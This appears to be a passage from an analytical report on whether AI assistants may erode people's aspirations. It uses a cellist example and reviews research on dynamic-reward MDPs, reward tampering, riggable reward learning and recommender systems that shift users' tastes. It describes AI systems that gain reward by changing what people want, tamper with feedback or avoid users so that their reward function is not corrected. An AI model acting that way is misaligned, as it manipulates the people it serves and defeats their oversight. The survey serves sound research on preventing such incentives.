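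However, Elster's original problem is broader than his definition. He asks why satisfied wants should be the criterion when wants "may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice", and this can happen even when options do not shrink. If the AI's service changes what the cellist wants, her satisfaction is weak evidence that the service was good for her. It would be just as weak if the AI had talked her into practising six hours a day.

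### Making people easy to please

Adaptive preferences usually form without anyone intending them. But if satisfied desire is what makes a life go well, it might seem good to produce such preferences deliberately, by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy.

The best-known case is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a passage that Zinke quotes, Parfit tells the reader, "I am about to make your life go better", and proposes to inject an addictive drug. The reader will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and Parfit will supply enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections bring no pleasure, but they add 365 strong, satisfied desires a year. Hardly anyone thinks this would make the reader's life better.

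The philosopher Richard Arneson illustrates the difficulty with a person deciding what to care about. She would normally ask which things are worth caring about. But if her good consists in having her desires satisfied, only the strength of each new desire and its chance of being satisfied matter, so she should pick whatever she is surest to get. Arneson thinks this counts against the desire-satisfaction theory and in favor of the view that some things are good for people whether or not they desire them.

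On Arneson's account of the desire theory, the cellist has chosen badly. A taste for practice might take years to acquire, and she would then have to play a lot of scales and face some disappointment. She already likes lying on the sofa, and she can do that at any time. Counting only idealized desires doesn't help much, because a better-informed cellist would know that her desire for the sofa is more likely to be satisfied.

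Zinke applies the same thought to moral theory. One can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to match it or by changing the preference to match the facts. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, someone could give her an apple or get her to prefer bananas. If Ben is starving, someone could give him food or persuade him that he would like to be dead. Preference utilitarianism, on which only total preference satisfaction matters, provides no built-in reason to favor the apple or the food. Zinke accepts that changing preferences is sometimes better, as with Ann's singing. It may also be better when a couple can afford only one honeymoon and one wants the sea and the other the mountains.

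The obvious objection is that people have preferences about their preferences. If Ann wants nobody to interfere with her wish to be a pop star, changing that wish would frustrate a second-order desire. The reply from second-order desires relies on the same kind of protection. Zinke's answer is to change the higher desire first. Once Ann no longer minds interference, changing her wish violates none of her preferences. If a still higher desire protects the second-order one, that desire has to change even earlier, and if the levels never end, all the relevant preferences have to change at once.

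Zinke sees one possible exception, a preference that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody ever change this very wish. Removing it would violate it. But that would frustrate only one preference, and the new satisfactions could easily outweigh the loss.

For actual people the procedure would be short. The cellist wants to want to practise, and she may also want never to lose that wish, but she probably has no higher desire to protect that one. If the AI's goal were simply to maximize satisfied preferences, her wish to grow would delay it by only a step or two. Whether a real system would have any reason to take those steps depends on how its designers write its objective.

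Zinke doubts that anyone should follow this procedure all the way. She imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates a very strong preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes its user passionately want it to be even. Everyone connected to the machine would have as much preference satisfaction as the world could provide, so a consistent preference utilitarian would have to say that people are obliged to connect themselves and each other. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, though she allows that some readers may not.

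### Which desires should count

Preference theorists can try to exclude such cases by restricting which desires count. One natural restriction gives priority to the desires people already have. Zinke's version of this principle is to satisfy actual preferences first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This rules out the drug and the machine, because nobody wanted what they provide until the drug or machine made them want it.

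Under the principle, the cellist's wish to be musical still counts against the AI after it has faded, because the AI was supposed to fulfil it and did not. But the principle applies equally if she thought it over and rejected the wish for good reasons, and then the AI would be pursuing an ambition she had discarded. The exception for impossible desires is also risky when the AI judges what is possible, since an AI that found her progress hopeless could treat her like Ann. The principle also doesn't protect a child who grows up in comfort and never forms the wish, because there is no earlier desire to honor.

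Zinke suspects that preference utilitarianism cannot justify the principle anyway. If only total satisfaction matters, existing preferences have no special weight, and the reasons for favoring them seem to come from elsewhere, such as respect for a person's autonomy or identity. A theory that valued the things people want, rather than the match between wants and facts, might avoid this problem, because it would have its own reason to start from existing desires. Ann wants to be a pop star, not to have satisfied preferences in general, and someone who cares about what she wants has no reason to be pleased when she wants something else and gets it. Such a theory also seems closer to what people mean when they ask for an AI that gives them what they want. But preference utilitarians usually mean something else by maximizing satisfaction, so Zinke's criticism still applies to them.

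Parfit preferred to count global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would rather live without an addiction than live with one and a reliable supply of the drug. On this view, satisfying the desire for each daily injection adds nothing to how well the person's life goes, because the preference that counts is about the whole life. The same is true of the cellist's evenings on the sofa, both on this view and on Russell's definition of preferences as concerning complete futures.

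But people hold global desires at particular times, and these can change like any other desire. Parfit's drug creates a craving and leaves the rest of the person's mind alone, so the addict can still wish he had never met Parfit. Comfort may change more of the cellist's mind. After ten years she may look back over her whole life, including her time on the sofa, and prefer it to the one she once hoped for. Counting global desires would then favor leaving her as she is. Counting them protects people from influences that change only their local desires, but Zinke's machine changes their global desires too.

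The remaining option is to count only autonomous desires, and its results depend on what autonomy requires. On Colburn's account, the cellist's contentment would not count if it came from the flattering program, but it probably would if her wish had faded and she could acknowledge that without minding. Some people will think this gets the second case wrong, since it is the more likely one and the reason comfort seemed worrying. A stricter standard could require her to have decided to give up the wish. That would discount her contentment, but it would also discount many other preferences, including most people's taste in food.

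Adopting any such standard also means giving up some of the neutrality that made the reply from second-order desires attractive. Designers who count only autonomous desires have not ranked playing the cello above lying on a sofa, but they have decided which ways of coming to like the sofa are acceptable, and the cellist may disagree.

Discounting her contentment also doesn't bring her old wish back. If her present liking for the sofa doesn't count, and she no longer wants to be musical, then she has no desire on the subject that the AI could serve. To find one, the AI would have to go back to what she wanted before, or work out what she would want if her life had gone differently.

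## Reward functions that an AI can influence

Whether an AI would have any reason to wear down the cellist's wish depends on what its designers told it to maximize. Computer scientists have studied this with small mathematical models, in which they can calculate the best strategy for a given objective and check whether it changes the person. Although the models are crude, researchers can use them to determine exactly when an AI gains by changing what someone wants. It can gain this way even when every score it receives comes from the person it serves.

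### Decisions when preferences can change

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives every step a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies what the AI would do in every situation. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

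The reward function in a Markov decision process (MDP) never changes. That is fine for the score in a game, but people's preferences do change, and AI systems can change them. To account for this, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proposes an extension called the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP).

A DR-MDP has five components: the states of the world, the cognitive states the person could be in, the AI's actions, a transition rule, and a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. The transition rule covers changes in both the world and the person. If the AI puts on a film instead of suggesting a lesson, the rule gives the probability that the cello stays in its case and the probability that the cellist cares a little less about it tomorrow. Because each cognitive state has its own reward function, the same evening can get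 different scores depending on which cognitive state's function is used.

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define someone's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would infer about their evaluations at that moment. This rather deflationary definition has odd results. A woman's reward function changes when she has eaten breakfast and no longer wants it, but few people would say that her values have changed. Carroll and colleagues concede this, but reply that current methods can't reliably separate lasting preferences from hunger, mood or error, so some of what looks like changing preferences will always be something else. The model therefore treats the cellist's tiredness one evening, which passes by morning, as the same kind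 of event as a permanent loss of interest.

Someone has to decide whether today's, yesterday's or tomorrow's version of her should score today's evening. Treating her cognitive state as part of the world's state, so that a single reward function can take it into account, would simplify the formalism but leave that decision open, or settle it without anyone noticing.

Whether an AI influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. In a DR-MDP, the baseline for this comparison is a policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences the person's reward function if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states relative to that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward function, so there is no incentive if even one optimal policy does not.

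The baseline is harder to specify outside a model. If everyone else has an AI too, the cellist's family can get superb wedding music whether or not her own AI does anything, and her wish might fade for that reason. By this definition, her AI would then have had no influence on the wish. It would have influenced the wish only by keeping it from fading.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that state, he scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at -100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100 and doing nothing at -100. Each version of Bob applies his scores to every step, including steps when he would be in the other state, so the natural Bob doesn't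 want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them.

No policy is best by both reward functions, so the designers have to choose how to combine them. One appealing way is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step and add up the scores, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The AI maximizes the expected sum of R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t, where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t, sₜ is the state of the world, and aₜ is the AI's action. This seems respectful because the person living through each moment is the one who judges it.

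With a horizon of one step, the AI leaves Bob alone, because doing nothing earns 10 and influencing him earns -100. With two steps, influencing him earns -100 and then 100, for a total of 0, while doing nothing earns 20. With three steps, influencing him earns a total of 100 and doing nothing earns 30. At that horizon and every longer one, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him that way. The AI does this even though it takes his initial objection fully into account, because the objection counts only once while his later enthusiasm counts at every step after that.

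A defender of real-time reward could answer that the scores must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, the natural Bob should object more strongly when the AI plans further ahead. The paper responds that the other Bob could do the same. Each version would keep raising its scores to outvote the other, with no obvious place to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that we can compare how strongly the same person feels at different times, which philosophers dispute.

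The paper then gives a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates working out when she is tired but loves it once she is energized. Many people who object to what happened to Bob will at least be tempted to approve of the nudge, though it may be paternalistic. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on their structure and numbers can treat them differently.

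This matters for the cellist because her case resembles both. An AI that coaxed her off the sofa would be doing roughly what Diana's trainer does, and one that let her wish fade would be closer to Bob's recommender. Her second-order desire would help distinguish the two, but a DR-MDP does not represent preferences about changes in preference separately. Her desire can affect the calculation only through the scores she gives to particular steps.

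### Comfort against challenge

In an example made for this report, a person starts out wanting to grow. At each step, an AI can offer a challenge, provide comfort, or do nothing. One step of comfort makes the person permanently content, while the other two actions leave the desire for growth unchanged. The scores are given below.

| The AI's action | Score while the person wants growth | Score once the person is content |
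|---|---|---|
| Challenge | +2 | -6 |
| Comfort | -4 | +6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Constant challenge earns 2 points of real-time reward at each step, or 2H over a horizon of H steps. Constant comfort loses 4 points at the first step and earns 6 at each later step, for a total of 6H - 10. Challenge has the higher total over one step (2 versus -4) and two steps (4 versus 2). Comfort has the higher total over three steps (8 versus 6) and ten steps (50 versus 20).

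The AI would earn less by letting the person grow first, because each step of challenge before the switch to comfort earns 2 points instead of the 6 from a step of contentment. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to provide comfort at every step. This is an influence incentive by the paper's definition, because the person would still have wanted growth if the AI had done nothing. The same policy would get -40 if all ten steps were scored by the person's original preferences.

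A theorem in the paper applies when there are two possible cognitive states, the effects of actions are certain, and the person can't change back. In these cases, real-time reward creates an influence incentive over a long enough horizon if some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it. Changing the person loses only a limited amount of reward, and the higher average eventually makes up for it. In the illustration, the long-run averages are 6 with the change and 2 without it. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he can change back, but real-time reward creates an influence incentive there too.

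A stronger initial objection doesn't prevent this. If the person scored the first step of comfort at -1,000 instead of -4, challenge would score higher over any horizon of up to 251 steps, and comfort would score higher from 252 steps, or a little over eight months at one step a day.

This result depends on how highly a content person scores comfort. If they scored it at only 2, the same as challenge gets now, comfort would never catch up. And if someone absorbed in learning gave it 9 points a step, while contentment brought 6, the AI would gain by preserving the desire for growth, and even by giving that desire to contented people, if it could. An AI that maximizes real-time reward will therefore tend to move people, if it can, towards whatever preferences it can satisfy to the highest score, and the theorem doesn't show that this would make them lazy.

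Whether those preferences are lazy ones is an empirical question. There is some reason to think they are, since a desire to lie on the sofa is easier to satisfy than a desire to practice. But much depends on how the designers measure the cellist's satisfaction. Practice will probably score badly if they ask her every night how much she enjoyed the evening, but it might score well if they ask how glad she is to lead the life she does.

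### Looking less far ahead

If influence increases the AI's reward only over long horizons, an obvious remedy is to make the AI short-sighted. In the illustration, an AI that plans two steps ahead offers a challenge. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps offering challenges indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can help in two ways. Some kinds of influence take several steps, so an AI that plans over fewer steps cannot discover them in training. Other kinds are still possible but no longer worthwhile, because the AI gives up reward while changing the person and has no time to earn it back.

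But a shorter horizon can also keep an AI from accounting for the later harm its influence does. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets a high score from a user who hasn't yet learned to distrust it. Afterwards the user is disillusioned and gives everything lower scores. An AI that looks only one step ahead shows a trusting user clickbait, but a longer horizon leads it to hold back because later scores would drop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Longer horizons may create another problem, though, since a system that plans far enough ahead to protect a user's trust may also learn to raise its scores by getting the user addicted.

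The incentive to influence can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, not worthwhile with two to five, the best policy with six to fifteen, and again not worthwhile with sixteen or more. So a designer who tests a system at two horizons and finds no incentive at either can't rule out an incentive at the horizons between them.

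The same trade-off exists for the cellist. Practice is unpleasant at first and becomes rewarding only later, if at all. An AI that considered only this evening would put on the film every time, and she might lose her wish as a result, even though the AI would gain nothing from that loss. An AI that considered the next ten years could account for the benefit of months of dull scales, but also for the benefit of her no longer wanting to play.

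### Steering what the AI learns

The uncertainty built into Russell's preferred machines may not solve the problem. Depending on how a machine learns what the cellist wants, it may still have an incentive to favor one answer over another.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study AI systems that learn their reward function while acting to maximize it. They compare such a system to a child who asks one parent what career to aim for and accepts the answer. The child can earn 10 points if the answer is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine. If the child already knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

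Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. They call it uninfluenceable if facts about the environment that the agent can't control determine how likely each reward function is to be correct. The agent can then only find out about those facts. The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents are sure to agree and the child doesn't know what they will say, because asking either parent only reveals an answer that was already settled.

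Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't make banking more likely by asking one parent rather than the other, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career. The paper proves that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that yields the same expected reward functions and the same best behavior.

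Riggable learning can produce strange behavior. Even if the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her and ends up with 9 points instead of 1. In a simulated version where both parents would say medicine, the program avoided asking either of them. As long as it hadn't asked, it could give banking an even chance of being right, so it chose banking. It counted this as earning 4.9 points, but under the correct reward function it had earned -0.1.

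An AI could treat the cellist in the same way. Suppose it has noticed that she talks about lessons on the morning after a concert and about rest on Friday nights. If it takes her next answer as final and finds rest easier to provide, it will wait until Friday night to ask. The AI has timed its question to get the easier answer without changing her wishes, and she could correct that answer on Saturday if the AI still accepted corrections.

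*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward function that the user intends from the one that the system runs on, which the user may correct through feedback. Feedback tampering means improperly influencing how that feedback trains or updates the system's reward function. In the paper's example, a program on a grid is supposed to collect diamonds and leave rocks alone, but its initial reward function rewards collecting rocks instead of diamonds. Meeting the user corrects the mistake. The program can also step on squares that change its rewards directly, and the best policy for a standard system is to make both rocks and diamonds valuable and collect everything.

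One of the paper's remedies is to have the system judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to an easier one. But a system that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions may avoid the user to prevent a correction to its reward function. A system that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor touches the squares. These results depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through what the system does.

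The user in the grid example wants diamonds throughout, whereas the cellist's wish may have faded. If it has, an AI that provides comfort and records her as content has not misheard her or interfered with her feedback. Its reward function matches what she now wants because her wants have changed to match it. A check for feedback tampering would find nothing wrong unless it also required the AI to leave her earlier wish intact.

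Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a more promising idea with an envelope. An AI told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. If it is instead told to maximize the reward someone would have written had nobody turned the AI on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For the cellist, the target would be what she would have wanted without the AI. This target is uninfluenceable by definition, but it is hard to estimate and would ignore anything she had come to appreciate with the AI's help.

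*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models an observer who tries to infer the fixed reward function of a person whose behavior changes because they are still learning to act well. The paper proves that certain methods succeed under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. This model would fit the cellist if she had always valued music and was only learning how to pursue it. It fits less well if practising teaches her what to value, as Callard thinks it does for aspirants, because there may then be no fixed reward function to infer.

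### Recommender systems that change tastes

Researchers first worked out much of this for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) traces the worry to Russell, who argued that a system trained to maximize long-run engagement might learn to choose items partly for their effect on users' later interests. David Krueger and colleagues then described two ways a system could make its job easier, by attracting users who are easier to please or by changing the users it has.

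Kasirzadeh and Evans give an example of why the system might not detect its effect on users. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but they will react differently to an article about federal politics, and reading it may change what they want to read next. The system's choices therefore affect interests that influence its results but do not appear in its data.

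They also ran a simulation with Q-learning, a standard method for learning the long-run value of each action by trial and error. They did not instruct the program to polarize the simulated users or tell it that users had opinions. The program still consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched the new opinions then succeeded more reliably.

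Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared three recommender systems in simulation. One optimized for long-run engagement, another optimized only for the next choice, and a third was penalized for preference shifts that departed from those the researchers considered safe. Users' tastes stayed fairly diffuse under a recommender that picked items at random, which the researchers used to approximate having no recommender. The long-run system pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and the short-sighted one did the same less strongly. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the long-run system did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 percent worse than the penalized one.

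These results come from simulated users whose tastes changed according to rules the researchers chose. They show that an ordinary training method can find and exploit changeable preferences where they exist, but they provide little evidence about how easily real people's preferences change. The 2022 paper notes that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and the DR-MDP paper two years later still leaves open whether commercial systems have discovered harmful long-run strategies.

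The simulated users also cannot resist the system's influence, whereas real users sometimes do, for example by refusing to click on things they enjoy but don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses a game to model how users with inconsistent preferences interact with an algorithm that responds to them, and derives conditions under which the users can steer it. This assumes that they still want to steer it. While she still wanted to be musical, the cellist could train her AI to stop suggesting films, but once she lost that desire, she would have no reason to.

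Other recent work recommends that AI systems adapt as people change. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) concludes that alignment cannot be an objective fixed once at training time, and describes methods that evaluate a system over a whole course of interaction. This is sensible when people change for reasons of their own. But if the AI's service leads the cellist to prefer the sofa, a system that tracks her preferences perfectly will adapt to the new preference without registering an error.

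### Erosion that pays and erosion by accident

An AI might weaken someone's desire for growth because it gains by doing so, as in the illustration with challenge and comfort, or as a side effect that brings it no gain or loss. The paper's definition of an influence incentive deliberately covers both cases. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an AI whose only objective is to behave as randomly as possible. If random behavior happens to change people's preferences, the best policy will change them, and that counts as an influence incentive even though the objective has nothing to do with people.

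Earlier researchers, including Everitt, usually reserved the word "incentive" for cases where the AI could benefit from controlling the thing in question. A rough test is to ask whether the AI's policy would still be good by its own objective if the person's preferences could not change. In the illustration, providing comfort is good by the AI's objective only because it changes the person. If the person could never become content, they would score comfort at -4 every time, and the AI would be making a mistake by providing it.

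Now suppose that the AI gets one point for each errand it completes, and that each errand it takes over leaves the person slightly less interested in learning to do things. The AI's best policy is to take over every errand it can, which reduces the person's interest. This loss does not affect the AI's score, and the AI would do the same errands if the person's interests could not change.

Shortening the horizon, or keeping the AI unaware during training that it can influence people, may remove the AI's gain from eroding a desire. Neither measure prevents accidental influence, as in the errands example. Some researchers have defended such measures on the assumption that accidental influence is usually milder than influence the AI gains from. The 2022 simulation gives that assumption modest support, since the short-sighted recommender moved people's tastes less than the long-run one did, though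 it still moved them. The DR-MDP paper adds that accidental influence doesn't appear to be harmless in many real settings, so its definition includes accidental influence too.

Some of the influence may come from designers' choices rather than the AI's. Kanwal and Tran, who build on DR-MDPs, distinguish the actions an AI selects from the way designers set up the interaction, such as how it presents options or asks for feedback. They also model beliefs separately from preferences. Both distinctions help explain the cellist's case. If her AI plays the next film by default, a designer's decision may have affected her wish more than anything the AI learned. The program that made her playing sound like a performance changed what she believed about her progress. A DR-MDP would record that in the same way as a change in what she valued.

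For someone like her, accidental erosion seems the more likely of the two. It only requires that the AI's help has some effect on what people want and that nobody accounts for it. The AI doesn't have to plan years ahead, and its scores don't have to favor contentment over growth. Ruan describes an AI delegate of this kind, which acts on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their ability to revise it.

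## Which version of a person an AI should serve

Suppose the cellist's wish to be musical has faded after ten years with her AI. The AI failed her by the standards she started with, but it has done very well by her present ones. Anyone who asks whether it served her preferences has to choose between these standards. The AI's designers made that choice when they decided what it should maximize, even if they never thought about it.

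One choice is real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven other objectives, and the results differ greatly in the illustration with challenge and comfort. The person who wants growth scores challenge at +2 and comfort at -4. One step of comfort makes her permanently content, and she then scores challenge at -6 and comfort at +6. Doing nothing always scores 0.

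| Objective | How the AI scores each step | What it does in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | By the preferences she ends up with | Comfort |
| Initial reward | By the preferences she starts with | Challenge |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had if the AI had done nothing | Challenge |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at that step, which the AI may not influence | Challenge |
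| Myopic reward | By her preferences at that step, looking no further ahead | Challenge |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | By every version's preferences, with none worse served than by inaction | Nothing |

Four of the seven protect her desire for growth in the illustration, but a real person would be a harder case for them.

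### Judging by the end or by the beginning

The argument for final reward is that people often understand their choices better afterwards. The cellist can't properly judge years of practice until she has learned to hear what it was for. But the AI can choose which version of her does the judging. Even over a single step, comfort scores +6, because she is content by the time she judges it, while challenge scores only +2. Over ten steps the totals are 60 and 20. Final reward also leaves out her initial objection, which real-time reward at least counts once.

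Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then earn a good rating by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative. They admit the comparison is a bit of a stretch, because it treats each answer's effect on a rater as a small change of preference.

Initial reward removes this incentive. Her later enthusiasm for comfort doesn't count toward the reward, so the AI gains nothing by producing it. The reply from second-order desires seems to need just such an AI, one that keeps serving her wish to grow even if she loses it.

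But someone who wants to grow usually expects her standards to change as well. Suppose the cellist likes Bach and can't bear anything written after 1900. If her lessons go well, she may come to love music that she now finds ugly, and to think her old taste rather narrow. An AI that scores the next thirty years by her present taste would count those later pleasures as losses and steer her back to Bach, even though she hoped to outgrow that taste. This problem doesn't show up in the illustration because the person there scores challenge at +2 forever, and she never grows in a way that changes her scores.

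Carroll and colleagues give a small example of how obstructive such an AI could be. In a cooking game, a human player starts out caring about the team's score and about delivering finished dishes, but she comes to enjoy whatever task she does. Suppose she is about to drop an onion into a pot, which would help the team. A robot partner that maximizes initial reward has a reason to block her. If she handles the onion, she will start to like working with onions and will deliver fewer dishes, even though delivering them is what she originally cared about.

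In reward lock-in, an AI holds a person to the preferences he had when its designers measured them. If a user, Bob, is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Measuring his preferences again every year may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

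An AI that maximizes initial reward can also drive someone away from the preferences it is supposed to honor. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing to become one, but his AI could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it. An AI that maximizes initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one indefinitely, even though he then scores every step at -10. This failure is less obvious than Bob's because Derek was willing to be unhappy, but he presumably didn't mean to authorize an AI that would never let him quit.

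Final reward produces an even odder plan, in which the AI keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of everything he wrote.

One could repair initial reward by having the AI replan at every step using the person's latest preferences. It would then stop encouraging Derek as soon as he disliked being a poet. Such an AI has no reason to change the cellist, but it adopts whatever preferences she develops. If her pleasant evenings accidentally wore away her wish, it would start serving the contented person she had become.

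*The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of well-being, describes much the same dilemma without AI. If people judge a change in their desires by their earlier desires, almost every change looks like a mistake, including giving up what they wanted as children. If they judge it by their later desires, they do best to want whatever already happens, like the users of Zinke's preference adjustment machine.

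### Keeping the AI's influence out

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for the changes that would have happened anyway. The AI scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that step without the AI. In the illustration, she would have kept wanting growth, so the AI offers challenge.

But people also lose heart without an AI's influence. If she might have become content by a given step when left alone, the AI weights the two sets of scores by their probabilities. When the chance that she would have become content is above 25 percent, challenge has a negative expected score and the AI does nothing. Above 40 percent, it provides comfort. Someone who was likely to give up without the AI therefore gets no help to keep going, though she may need it most. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that an AI with this objective doesn't help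 people improve beyond what they would have managed alone. The objective doesn't reliably prevent harm either, since Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, and so the AI makes him one.

Under constrained real-time reward, the AI maximizes real-time reward without influencing the person's cognitive states. This looks ideal in the illustration because the constraint rules out comfort but permits challenge, which is assumed not to change what she wants.

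The cellist hopes that real practice will have an effect. If a year of lessons works, she will come home impatient to play, which she would not have done without the AI. The constraint forbids the lessons for that reason. It rules out fulfilling her second-order desire just as it rules out removing it, because the AI would have caused either change. A cognitive state also includes beliefs, so teaching her to read music might break the rule too. And if she would have become discouraged in her second winter without the AI, the AI has to let that happen. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, an AI under this constraint does nothing at all, including the one where Diana's personal trainer has to leave her on the couch.

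Myopic reward permits influence but shortens the AI's horizon to a single step, so in the illustration the AI always offers challenge.

This depends on the person who wants growth disliking comfort from the start, which is hard to believe. The cellist, for example, enjoys her idle evenings. If the person scored comfort at +3 instead of -4, the myopic AI would provide it immediately, and she would be permanently content. Initial reward would also fail, because each comfortable step would now earn more than each challenge by her original scores. Both objectives protect her only if she dislikes the idle evenings themselves, but she objects to what they lead to.

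It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the whole session. Such a system chooses one video at a time, but its prediction includes that video's effects on later viewing. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under fairly mild assumptions, the system will end up behaving like one that plans for the long run if engineers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices.

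### A veto for every version

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, in which "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person the AI could bring about would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that it could not be improved for one version without being made worse for another.

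The proposal permits influence when every version of the person prefers it to inaction. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher will each prefer their own work, but both think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. The AI doesn't need to compare how strongly different versions feel, because each version compares the AI's policy only with inaction. Carroll and colleagues see their test as a generalization of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires the person to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

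In the illustration, ParetoUD permits only inaction. Suppose the AI plans *c* steps of challenge and *m* steps of comfort. The version who wants growth gives this plan 2*c* - 4*m* points, so she accepts it only if it has at least twice as many challenges as comforts. The content version gives it 6*m* - 6*c* points, so she accepts it only if it has at least as many comforts as challenges. Both conditions hold only when *c* and *m* are zero. Choosing between plans at random doesn't help, because the same conditions apply to the average numbers of steps.

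Here, the contented version of the cellist can veto even a plan of constant challenge, although that version would never exist if the plan were followed. It seems odd to deny the cellist lessons because someone she will never become would have disliked them.

The result is stranger if the content version scores each challenge at -1 instead of -6 and the AI plans five steps. She still vetoes a plan of five challenges, which she scores at -5. But a plan of four challenges and one comfort passes, because the version who wants growth scores it at +4 and the content version scores it at +2. Replacing one challenge with the step that ends the desire for growth therefore makes the plan acceptable. Each version can object to a plan's total score, but neither can object to being replaced by the other, because the model doesn't score that separately.

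Carroll and colleagues acknowledge how cautious ParetoUD is, and suggest that if it leaves an AI nothing to do, people should perhaps ask whether to build that AI. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

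### What people would want if they knew more

Under privileged reward, the designers pick one set of preferences and score everything by it. If they pick the preferences of the person who wants growth, the AI offers challenge, and if they pick those of the content person, it offers comfort. This is fine if they pick well, but the objective gives them no basis for choosing.

The best-known suggestion for choosing a version is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It proposes that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together", and should act where those wishes agreed. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so giving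 him box A would not help him.

The phrase about the people we wished we were makes second-order desires part of the procedure. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and claims to be protecting others, but actually hates Steve. Fred also thinks hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI predicts that this hope would deepen over the years and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it does not treat the killing as what Fred really wants. It would presumably also treat the cellist's wish to want to practise as a better guide to what she wants than her evenings on the sofa.

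Yudkowsky also avoids freezing people's present standards. He asks whether "the past [should] have a veto over the future", and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would be appalled, including by changes that later Americans regard as moral progress. But he also limits the influence of distant future selves. The further an imagined self is from the actual person, the less weight its positive instructions should have, though it should still be able to warn her about something she will regret.

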